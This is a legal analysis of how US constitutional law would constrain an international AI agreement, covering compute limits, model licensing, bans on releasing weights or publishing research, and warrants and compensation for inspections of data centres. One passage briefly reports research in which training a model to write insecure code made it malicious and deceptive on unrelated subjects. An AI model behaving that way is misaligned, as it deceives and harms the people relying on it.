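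The Court struck down the ban by five votes to three. When the government bans speech because of its content, it must show a "compelling" interest. The Court agreed that the United States has a vital interest in complying with international law, but held that a treaty does not automatically make an interest compelling. It did not decide whether protecting diplomats' dignity was a compelling interest. Outside the District, Congress protected diplomats with a narrower law against harassment and intimidation, so the ban on signs was unnecessary.

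The justices upheld the part of the same law that let police disperse groups near embassies, because a lower court had limited it to groups that threatened an embassy's security or peace. A court would probably treat an AI agreement similarly. The agreement would be evidence that the danger is serious, but the government would still have to prove the danger and explain why a narrower rule would not work. If another party to the agreement managed with a narrower rule, a challenger would cite that as evidence that one could work.

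### Reservations for free speech

The United States has dealt with this conflict in earlier treaties. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to ban propaganda for war and some advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. US courts protect much of this speech, so the US *Reservations and Declarations* on the covenant begin with a reservation that Article 20 "does not authorize or require" action restricting the speech and association that US law protects. The government deposited its ratification on 8 June 1992, according to *US Ratification of International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*.

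The United States took the same approach in its *Reservations and Declarations* on the convention against racial discrimination but started earlier, issuing a statement about free speech when it signed and adding a reservation when it ratified. An early statement is useful because other governments learn about the problem while they can still respond to it.

A similar reservation would protect the United States from having to choose between its constitution and duty 3, but it would harm the other parties much more. Germany can enforce its own hate-speech laws even if the United States has none. But if one American developer lawfully posts its model weights online, people everywhere can download them, so China would gain little from suppressing its own developers' weights. China also would not know how much the reservation exempted until US courts had ruled.

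Negotiators could instead write the free-speech limit into the agreement itself. The 1988 United Nations convention on drug trafficking requires countries, subject to their constitutional principles, to make public incitement to drug offences a crime. This wording treats every party alike and needs no reservation. It also lets each party decide how much its constitution allows.

### The tests a court would apply

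A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does, the test the court applies depends mainly on whether the rule targets the content of speech and whether it stops speech before publication.

| Type of rule | Example from AI | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates conduct that is not speech | A limit on a data centre's electricity use | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |
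| Burdens speech regardless of its content | A size limit on model files that anyone may post | Intermediate scrutiny: the rule serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
| Depends on what the speaker says | A ban on explaining a particular training method | Strict scrutiny: the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Forbids a particular publication in advance | An order stopping a journal from printing a named paper | Near-certain and very serious harm |
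| Requires a licence to speak | Official approval before a researcher may publish | Clear standards, a prompt decision and court review, with the burden on the government to justify a refusal |

A rule can fall under more than one row. Advance orders and licensing systems are both prior restraints, which courts have long distrusted because they let the government suppress speech before the public can judge it.

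*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the most useful recent example of intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, but found that Congress's concern about Chinese access to the data of 170 million American users was unrelated to what they posted. It gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security. It did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might manipulate what users saw, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow.

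### A compute threshold on training

A training limit is the easiest of the likely restrictions to defend because it depends only on the number of operations used. A run of 10^25 FLOP breaks a limit of 10^24 whether the model will write poetry or predict the weather. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop that customers used for prostitution, because the law targeted conduct that had nothing to do with books. The government could similarly argue that running chips is conduct rather than speech.

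A developer would reply that training creates something expressive. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) draws on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's custom wedding websites as "pure speech" even though she sold them as a product. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution that sets out the values they should have, so the comparison has some force. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi, 2026) argues more broadly that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media companies' decisions about which posts to show.

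A law can burden speech by singling out the tools that speakers use, so a developer could also compare chips to printing presses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers.

The government has the better argument. Minnesota singled out the press, whereas a compute threshold would also cover models that produce no language. Developers could still give a model below the limit any values they liked. Even if a court decided that the threshold burdened speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and defer to Congress on the risk, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case.

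Mark and Scher are more cautious in their 2025 study. They warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright ban on development could come close to a classic prior restraint, which forbids particular speech in advance. This seems too pessimistic for a numerical limit, because nobody has identified a message that the government wants to suppress. Their warning would be more convincing if the limit were so low that nobody could build a useful language model, or if Congress exempted medical models but not models that discuss politics.

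### A licence before public access

Congress might also require a licence before a developer offers a model to the public. This is harder to defend than a training limit because the regulator would be judging a finished product that produces text.

Courts are unlikely to give AI models free-speech rights soon, but the people who use them have those rights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to create, much as they protect other tools of expression. People also have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Bartholdi argues that this right covers AI output whatever its source.

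Lower courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In a May 2025 case about the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that it is at that early stage, but let the company raise its users' right to receive that output.

If a model's output is protected speech, it matters whether the licence tests are content-based. A regulator might test whether a model gives usable instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark and Scher compare blocking such instructions to regulating dangerous conduct, and contrast it with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But they accept that a court could reasonably find the tests content-based, because applying them requires somebody to read what the model writes.

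Safety tests can also affect unrelated speech. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious and deceptive on other subjects. If developers had to retrain a model to pass a weapons test, its answers about history or politics might change in ways the regulator didn't intend or notice. A developer could argue that the licence burdens far more speech than it appears to. The government's best response would be to test only for serious, measurable capabilities and let developers choose how to remove them.

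Procedure matters as much as the tests. The safeguards for speech licences come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Even a content-neutral licence needs some safeguards, because *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) required adequate standards and effective court review for permits to hold events in a park. Mark and Scher cite *Thomas* but go too far in suggesting that a content-neutral licence would not need the *Freedman* safeguards.

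A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows why courts insist on clear standards. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in California found that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech. The *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) relies on the timing and on officials' statements. The government announced its measures the day after Anthropic's chief executive publicly criticised its position, and officials complained in a department memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

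EFF, a digital rights group, notes in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that the judge did not decide whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are protected speech. A federal appeals court also upheld a parallel designation under a different law in September. Still, the case gives developers a good argument against a vague licensing law, because an official who could refuse any model "in the public interest" could punish a critic without leaving such an obvious record.

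A licence application would also force developers to disclose information. In March 2026 a federal court found that a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data was probably constitutional. Because the disclosures inform possible customers, the court treated them as commercial speech, which gets less protection (Reason, 2026). But Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that AI disclosure laws may violate the First Amendment, and call California an early test case.

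Disclosure rules are safest when they require facts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and similar categories. An application form that requires a model's training compute and test results should therefore be easier to defend than one that requires the developer to say whether it considers its model a threat to humanity. Duty 1, incident reporting, raises the same issue but mostly involves facts.

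### A ban on releasing weights

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights. Engineers write algorithms in languages such as Python, then read and discuss them, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way. A Lawfare essay takes the same view, saying that weights function "solely as machine-readable instructions".

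The distinction is sensible, but the precedents are weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. They rely heavily on *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the export rules of the time required a licence. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers used source code, the human-readable version of a program, to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

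Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. But the Third Circuit pointed out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the *Bernstein* court expressed "no opinion" on object code, because it had no evidence about how people used it. The Ninth Circuit also withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, and even as an informal guide it doesn't show that weights lack protection.

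Two later appeals decisions are still in force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit presumed that the amendment also protects object code when programmers use it to communicate with each other. But it still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, applying intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the program could do. A court could therefore treat model weights as speech and still uphold a ban on publishing them.

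In February 2026 the Third Circuit gave the government another argument by holding that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. The case involved Defense Distributed, which publishes files for making guns with 3D printers, and a New Jersey law that made it a crime to distribute such files to people without a gun manufacturer's licence. Under the ruling, anyone claiming protection has to show that the particular use of the code expresses something. The ability to communicate is not enough, since conduct such as robbing a bank can also teach someone how to do it.

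A court applying this test considers the code's technical nature and purpose, how people use it, what it communicates, and who is communicating with whom. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain its files well enough and it had declined a chance to add detail. The court did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the decision "a new test and a new obstacle", while Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that it improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. Both descriptions are fair, because the court rejected automatic protection for code but left room for a better-prepared case.

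The Supreme Court could soon change the test. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", arguing that the appeals courts disagree on this. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). By 2 December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

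Under the Third Circuit's test, the result would probably depend on who released the weights and why. A company that posts a large model so that customers can run a chatbot is mainly distributing a tool. A university that released a small model alongside a paper, so that other scientists could study how it stores facts, would have a much better free-speech claim than Defense Distributed did. Mark and Scher treat the obscurity of weights as a reason to deny protection, but scientists often share data that nobody can interpret without instruments.

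Mark and Scher also suggest that a ban on open release could survive strict scrutiny by analogy with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The precedent helps the government defend restrictions aimed at future AI harms. But the case concerned help coordinated with those groups, and the Court expressly declined to approve limits on independent speech that might benefit them. A developer who posts weights publicly looks more like an independent speaker.

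A ban would have the best chance of surviving a free-speech challenge if it covered only models that exceeded a compute threshold or had shown a specific dangerous capability, and if it let qualified researchers study the weights under controlled conditions. It should probably exclude weights that are already public, because the government would struggle to show that removing them from American websites protects anyone when copies exist elsewhere.

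### A ban on publishing research methods

A research ban is the hardest restriction to defend because it targets ideas that people express to one another. Mark and Scher conclude that making AI research legally secret by classifying it would lead to classic prior restraints.

In the most famous attempt at such a restraint, the Nixon administration tried in 1971 to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. Mark and Scher take from this case the standard that the government must prove publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

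That wording comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Stewart, which only Justice White joined. In its own short opinion, the Court found only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The exact test is therefore less certain than Mark and Scher imply, though it is bound to be demanding. Some justices also noted that Congress had not authorised the government to seek such an order, so a clear AI statute would give the government a stronger position than the Nixon administration had.

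The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest model for such a statute. Under the act and its 1954 successor, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private researcher works it out without seeing government documents. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule. The 1954 act also lets the government ask a court to stop publication.

The government used that power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that a mistake could endanger "the right of life itself". The judge distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and no specific statute covered them. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The born-secret rule has been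 law for 80 years, but its only direct First Amendment test is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge.

A similar restriction on AI research would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. The judge in Wisconsin knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but the risks from AI are more speculative, and Mark and Scher doubt that a court would accept speculative risks as a justification, even existential ones. A new training method is also usually one of many contributions to a dangerous model, so it would be hard to show that a particular paper will surely cause a disaster.

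Restrictions on AI research would also cover a broader field than bomb design. *Restricted Research*, the research article in If Anyone Builds It's sister version of the draft agreement, covers any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI and all research into AI "beyond machine learning". Much of that is ordinary university computer science. The international technical body could also change the categories, so a researcher might have trouble finding out whether a planned lecture was legal.

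Supporters of a research ban have a serious practical argument. Open research into more efficient algorithms would gradually make any fixed training limit ineffective, and prosecuting someone after a method is published cannot make people forget it. If the method made dangerous AI cheap to build, free-speech law could stop the government from acting until it was too late.

But the same law protects scientists who want to check the government's claims about the danger or publish a defence against it. In the 1990s officials said strong encryption threatened national security and required a licence to publish it online. The government relaxed those controls in 2000, and encryption now protects everyday banking and messaging. This history is a good reason to make officials prove their case about AI to a judge, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

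A broad ban that punished researchers only after publication would avoid the special rule against prior restraints, but courts would probably still strike it down. The punishment would depend on what the researcher wrote, so a court would normally apply strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court has also been very reluctant to let governments punish people for publishing truthful information they obtained lawfully.

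The government can keep some research private without a general ban. It can classify its own work and require its employees and contractors to submit manuscripts for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit to such review. The government can also issue secrecy orders on patent applications, and according to *If Anyone Builds It*, it has issued hundreds on cryptography over the decades. These orders are of limited use for AI because researchers can publish many methods without applying for a patent.

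Researchers can also agree among themselves to keep a result secret. Mark and Scher describe how physicists, led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers early in the Second World War. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite's properties incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantities. Leading AI companies could make a similar agreement without violating the First Amendment, which restricts only the government. Officials would have to avoid threats, however, because in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that they may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf.

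### Drafting rules that could survive

Careful wording could change the result for most of these restrictions.

| Likely to fail | More likely to survive | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| "No person may train a model that can produce harmful text." | "No person may train a model above 10^24 FLOP without a licence." | The rule depends on operations and not on what the model writes. |
| "The agency may refuse to license any unsafe model." | "The agency must license a model within 60 days unless it proves that the model fails a listed test." | Officials have less room to favour or punish particular developers, and a court can check their decision. |
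| "No person may release model weights." | "No person may publicly release the weights of a new model above the threshold. Approved researchers may have access." | Small models and scientific study remain possible. |
| "No person may publish research that advances frontier AI." | "The government may ask a court to delay publication of specific instructions that would let a reader cause mass casualties." | A judge considers evidence about a particular document before any lasting ban. |

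A narrow research rule would be legally safer, but it would let most algorithmic progress continue and fall well short of what the draft agreement requires. A challenger could also argue that a rule with too many exceptions does little to prevent the harm it targets. Congress should therefore explain in the statute why it chose each limit, with evidence that a court can examine.

Both sides need quick court review, because a delay may cause a researcher to lose credit for a discovery and the government to lose any chance of keeping it secret. The statute could allow a short temporary order followed by a full hearing within days. Some of the hearing would probably have to be closed, because proving that a method is dangerous could mean explaining it. Mark and Scher note that the government often avoids prosecuting leaks for this reason.

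Negotiators should also plan for the United States losing in court. If a court struck down a research ban essential to the agreement, other parties could have grounds to suspend the training limit too. Putting the publication rules in a separate optional protocol that states could join or leave independently would let the training limit continue.

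## Letting international inspectors into private AI facilities

Duty 4 of the sample agreement would require the United States to admit international inspectors to data centres, most of which belong to private companies. *Reid v. Covert* established that a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights, so the inspections would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The government might also owe the owners money under the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Both amendments would apply even if the inspectors were foreign, because the federal government would be forcing the owners to admit them.

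### What inspectors would need to see

The simplest check is to count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting a data centre, counting its chips and setting up security cameras to make sure no one removes any. This reveals very little about what the company is doing.

Checking that the chips are not training a forbidden model is harder. The operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun some of the jobs to check the record, then work out whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a large training run. But to rerun a job they would need its code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Power readings are less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could reliably identify a job if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors. They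 are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still run models for users but the groups can't efficiently train one together. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds devices that intercept traffic between chips, interviews with staff, and whistleblower programmes. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet or lack serious testing, so early inspections would depend heavily on physical access and on people's willingness to talk. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is especially intrusive because it would give the international technical body supervised access to all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP before the run begins.

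One site can also have several owners. A property company may own the building, a cloud company may own the chips, and a developer may rent the chips to train a model on data licensed from someone else. The property company can let inspectors into the building, but it probably can't consent to a search of the developer's files. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars cloud companies from disclosing the contents of customers' files without consent or legal process, so Congress might need to add an exception. If exceeding the training limit were a crime, an engineer could invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination and refuse to answer questions.

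### When inspectors need a warrant

An inspection is lawful if the owner consents. The leading case on inspections without consent is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the working area of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business. A federal statute authorised inspections without a warrant, but the company's president, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without one. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the inspector needed a warrant.

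The warrant it required is fairly easy to get. Police searching for evidence of a crime must show probable cause to believe they will find it. For an administrative search, which checks compliance with regulation, an agency only has to show that it chose the business under a reasonable and neutral plan. A judge could therefore approve visits to every declared data centre in turn without evidence of wrongdoing. A warrant is less suitable for the continuous on-site verification in the draft agreement, because it normally authorises a particular search within a limited time.

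Some industries have less protection against warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search 6–3 because Burger worked in a "closely regulated" industry, whose members can expect little privacy from inspectors. Such inspections must still meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for that regulation to work, and the law must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

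*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and the Court struck it down 5–4 because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. The majority said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It declined to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". It also noted that police who suspect tampering can guard a register until a hearing takes place. Inspectors could similarly preserve a data centre's logs.

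### Whether AI data centres are closely regulated

AI data centres would probably not qualify for the exception today. The federal government does not license AI training, and the three state frontier laws mostly require disclosure. A judge might well think a data centre resembles a hotel, since both rent space to customers whose activities the owner may know little about.

A licensing statute would help. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless mine inspections, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that only industries with a long history of regulation can be inspected without a warrant. It reasoned that such a rule would always exempt a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each US commercial nuclear plant, and that meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless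 federal inspectors are on site. If Congress found that large training runs were comparably dangerous, and set clear limits on what inspectors could do, a court might accept the same arrangement at sites licensed for such runs.

The argument for inspecting without a warrant is much weaker for small clusters, since the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s could cover a university department or a hospital. It is weaker still for a suspected secret site, because the government wouldn't yet know whether the occupant was in the regulated industry. The government would also have to explain why it couldn't get a warrant, since a judge can issue one without alerting the owner. Congress should therefore plan on warrants and treat the exception for regulated industries as a fallback.

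### Consent through a licence or contract

The government could also ask for consent in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that only companies that accept oversight should be allowed to accumulate the huge numbers of advanced chips needed for frontier training. Congress could similarly require developers to consent to continuous inspection as a condition of a training licence.

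Courts have upheld some laws that make government benefits conditional on accepting inspections. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court let New York stop welfare payments to a mother who had refused a caseworker's home visit. The government would be in an even stronger position with companies that use its land. In 2025 the Energy Department selected four of its own sites for private AI data centres, and it could write inspection rights into the leases. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a developer with no federal business could refuse to sign.

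In the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress barred the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the convention, as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. If senators insisted on the same clause for AI, inspectors could not rely on consent given as a condition of a licence, and the government would need a warrant whenever an owner later refused entry.

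### Forced entry and trade secrets

Even if an inspection satisfies the Fourth Amendment, the government may have to compensate the facility's owner. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that this was a taking of property, even though the organisers visited only temporarily.

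The Court made exceptions that would cover most AI inspections. A search that is lawful under the Fourth Amendment is generally not a taking. The same is true of a reasonable health and safety inspection that the government requires in return for a permit, as long as the inspection is related to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. The majority cited inspections of nuclear material as an example.

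The permit must also be a real benefit, not merely permission to do something ordinary. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that justified this. If the government could prove the danger, a licence for a very large training run would be easier to defend than a licence to own 17 H100s, which would be more like permission to sell raisins.

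Permanently installing inspectors' cameras and network devices in a facility could also be a taking, unless a valid licence condition covered them. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept cable television equipment on her roof. The compensation could be trivial, since the usual payment to New York landlords was one dollar.

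Compensation for trade secrets could cost the government far more. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to use and disclose data it had submitted to register its pesticides. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended largely on the law in force when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 companies had notice from the statute of how the agency might use or disclose their data, so Monsanto had no such claim for later submissions.

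An AI statute could therefore tell developers, before they apply for a licence, that inspectors will examine their code, and the examination itself would then probably not be a taking. But developers would also want a promise that inspectors would keep the code secret, and a leak that broke it could give them a claim. The Court refused to block the pesticide agency's disclosures in advance because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not normally use the Fifth Amendment to keep inspectors out, even though compensation could not make leaked model weights secret again.

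### Paying to concentrate chips

The draft agreement would require countries to move every cluster above its size limit into declared facilities within 120 days. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for payment. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous because many companies already rent computing power that they use remotely.

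A court would probably still see forced relocation of chips as a taking, even if the owner kept legal title and remote access. The raisin growers in *Horne* kept a right to some of the proceeds from the raisins they gave up, but the Court found a taking because the government had taken physical control. A chip owner could make the same argument.

The amount of compensation would be harder to settle than whether it is owed. Compensation is normally the property's fair market value. The government could argue for paying less because the owner could still use the chips, or because the training limit had already reduced the chips' value. Owners would reply that the government shouldn't benefit from a fall in value that its own agreement had caused.

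The training limit itself is less likely to require payment, because it restricts how owners use their chips without taking possession of them. Owners sometimes win compensation for such restrictions, most clearly when a rule destroys nearly all of the property's value. Chips that can still run existing models would keep some of their value.

A federal appeals court drew a similar line in a foreign affairs case described in the Congressional Research Service's *United States Off the Hook for Vacated Terror Judgment against Libya* (2017). The government had taken over private claims against Libya. The court distinguished *Horne* as a case of physical appropriation and held that the owners of the claims were not entitled to compensation. If a Chinese inspector stole a company's secrets and a later president gave up the company's claim against China in a wider settlement, the company might get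 nothing for it.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The closest working precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the convention undermined the Fourth Amendment, although Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms had already won a requirement for criminal search warrants. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the convention, it required the president to certify that the government would obtain a warrant whenever an owner refused an inspection.

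Congress set out the procedure in a 1998 implementing act, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the next step depends on the type of inspection.

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the visit | To check what a plant has declared about its chemicals | Another country suspects a violation |
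| Notice to the owner | Within six hours of the US government hearing from the inspectorate, or as soon as possible afterwards | Whenever the US government considers appropriate |
| Warrant if the owner refuses | Administrative | Criminal |
| What the judge needs | A sworn statement that the plant is subject to inspection and the inspectorate chose it properly | Probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act |

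For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue the warrant if the government's statement covers the required points. The act does not require this for challenge inspections.

The Constitution may not require a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection, because under *Barlow's*, specific evidence of a violation can also support an administrative warrant. But *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), a case about searches after a house fire, requires a criminal warrant when the main purpose is to gather evidence of a crime. Congress could make it easier to inspect suspected AI sites by punishing violations of the training limit with civil penalties alone, though these would deter fewer people than prison.

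Other parts of the act reassure companies. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent accompanies almost every inspection team, but officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join. Inspectors generally can't examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. An AI statute could not simply copy the exclusion for research data, because AI inspectors would most need to see training code and logs.

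A company whose secrets leak can sue the United States for compensation, after giving a year's notice so that the government can first seek redress through diplomacy. Under the U.S. Code, once the company presents enough initial evidence, the government has to disprove the claim. The court also considers whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. In AI, such an appearance would be weak evidence of a leak, because rivals often develop similar methods independently.

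The act also lets the United States punish a foreign government that helped an inspector leak secrets. The penalties last at least five years unless that government pays compensation or the president grants a waiver. Some of them, such as the ban on arms sales, would have little effect on China, which has been unable to buy US weapons since 1989, but losing landing rights for its state-owned airlines would be more serious.

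### The exemptions and other countries' reactions

Two provisions of the act protect the government's own interests more directly. The president may refuse an inspection of any US facility if the inspection might threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. The Senate had demanded the ban on sending samples abroad in 1997, and the president certified that none would leave the country.

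The convention requires a country facing a challenge inspection to give the greatest degree of access, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. A warrant requirement is therefore compatible with the convention, at least if judges act quickly. The convention also lets governments restrict inspectors' access to protect national security, but it does not give presidents a general right to refuse inspections.

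Critics warned that other countries would copy the exemptions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* argued that they would backfire when other governments used them against US requests. It also pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had already accepted the convention's protections for secrets. The prediction is plausible but largely untested, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The exemptions might have contributed to that, since a government has less reason to accuse a rival that can refuse an inspection.

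For AI, a ban on exporting evidence might do less damage, because inspectors could rerun jobs on a computer inside the United States if both sides trusted it. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that each side can help secure, but nobody has built them. A presidential power to refuse inspections would be worse, because China could claim the same power for any site it called sensitive.

### Nuclear and biological inspections

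The United States negotiated a similar exemption for nuclear inspections. Its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives inspectors wider access to civilian nuclear activities, was ready for signature in 1998 but entered into force only in 2009. The protocol excludes activities of "direct national security significance" and any places or information associated with them. The United States decides when the exclusion applies.

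For other sites, the protocol relies on managed access, which lets the host protect secrets without turning inspectors away. A company might cover equipment, switch off screens or agree a fixed route through a building. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site for another visit. Under the 2006 implementing act, the government can seek an administrative warrant if the owner refuses entry.

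The exclusion did little harm because the United States already had nuclear weapons legally, and the inspectors mainly look for secret weapons programmes in countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. An AI training limit that covered the armed forces would be different, because military sites would be among the places other countries most wanted to check. Scher and colleagues seek a compromise in their draft, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This would be easier for the Pentagon to accept, but the automated tools would have to work well enough for China to trust them.

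Concern about secrets can also stop an agreement before anyone signs it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and countries spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add one. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put national security and commercial secrets at risk without reliably detecting cheating.

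AI companies could make much the same argument. The same chips can run a lawful chatbot or train a forbidden model, just as biological equipment can produce vaccines or weapons. But a large data centre is much easier to find than a small biological laboratory, and inspectors can at least count its chips. The comparison with biology is therefore more worrying for small clusters than for the largest sites.

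### A challenge inspection of a data centre

Suppose China suspects that a company is secretly training a model on 2,000 H100s in an Ohio warehouse. At the computing speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in just under six days.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable would be too slow for AI facilities. A government must get at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and it can then take up to 108 hours to admit them to the site. In those five days, the chips could perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, most of the computation needed to reach the ban's threshold. The draft AI agreement allows only 24 hours, in which the chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

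If Congress had copied the chemical weapons act for AI, the inspection would proceed roughly as follows.

| Stage | What has to happen | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline starts | The Executive Council considers China's evidence and approves an inspection | Approval needs consensus, so the United States can block it, and the draft sets no time limit |
| Hour 0 | The council calls for the inspection, and officials watch the site | The draft lets officials inspect people leaving, which may require individual suspicion under US law |
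| Within the 24 hours | The president decides whether to refuse on national security grounds | The act sets no deadline for the decision |
| Within the 24 hours | The two countries agree on the inspectors | The president can object to an individual, and no court can review the objection |
| Within the 24 hours | The government asks for consent | The owner can refuse without a reason, and may not be able to consent for its tenant |
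| Within the 24 hours | If the owner refuses, the government applies for a criminal warrant | The judge may find too little evidence or need more time |
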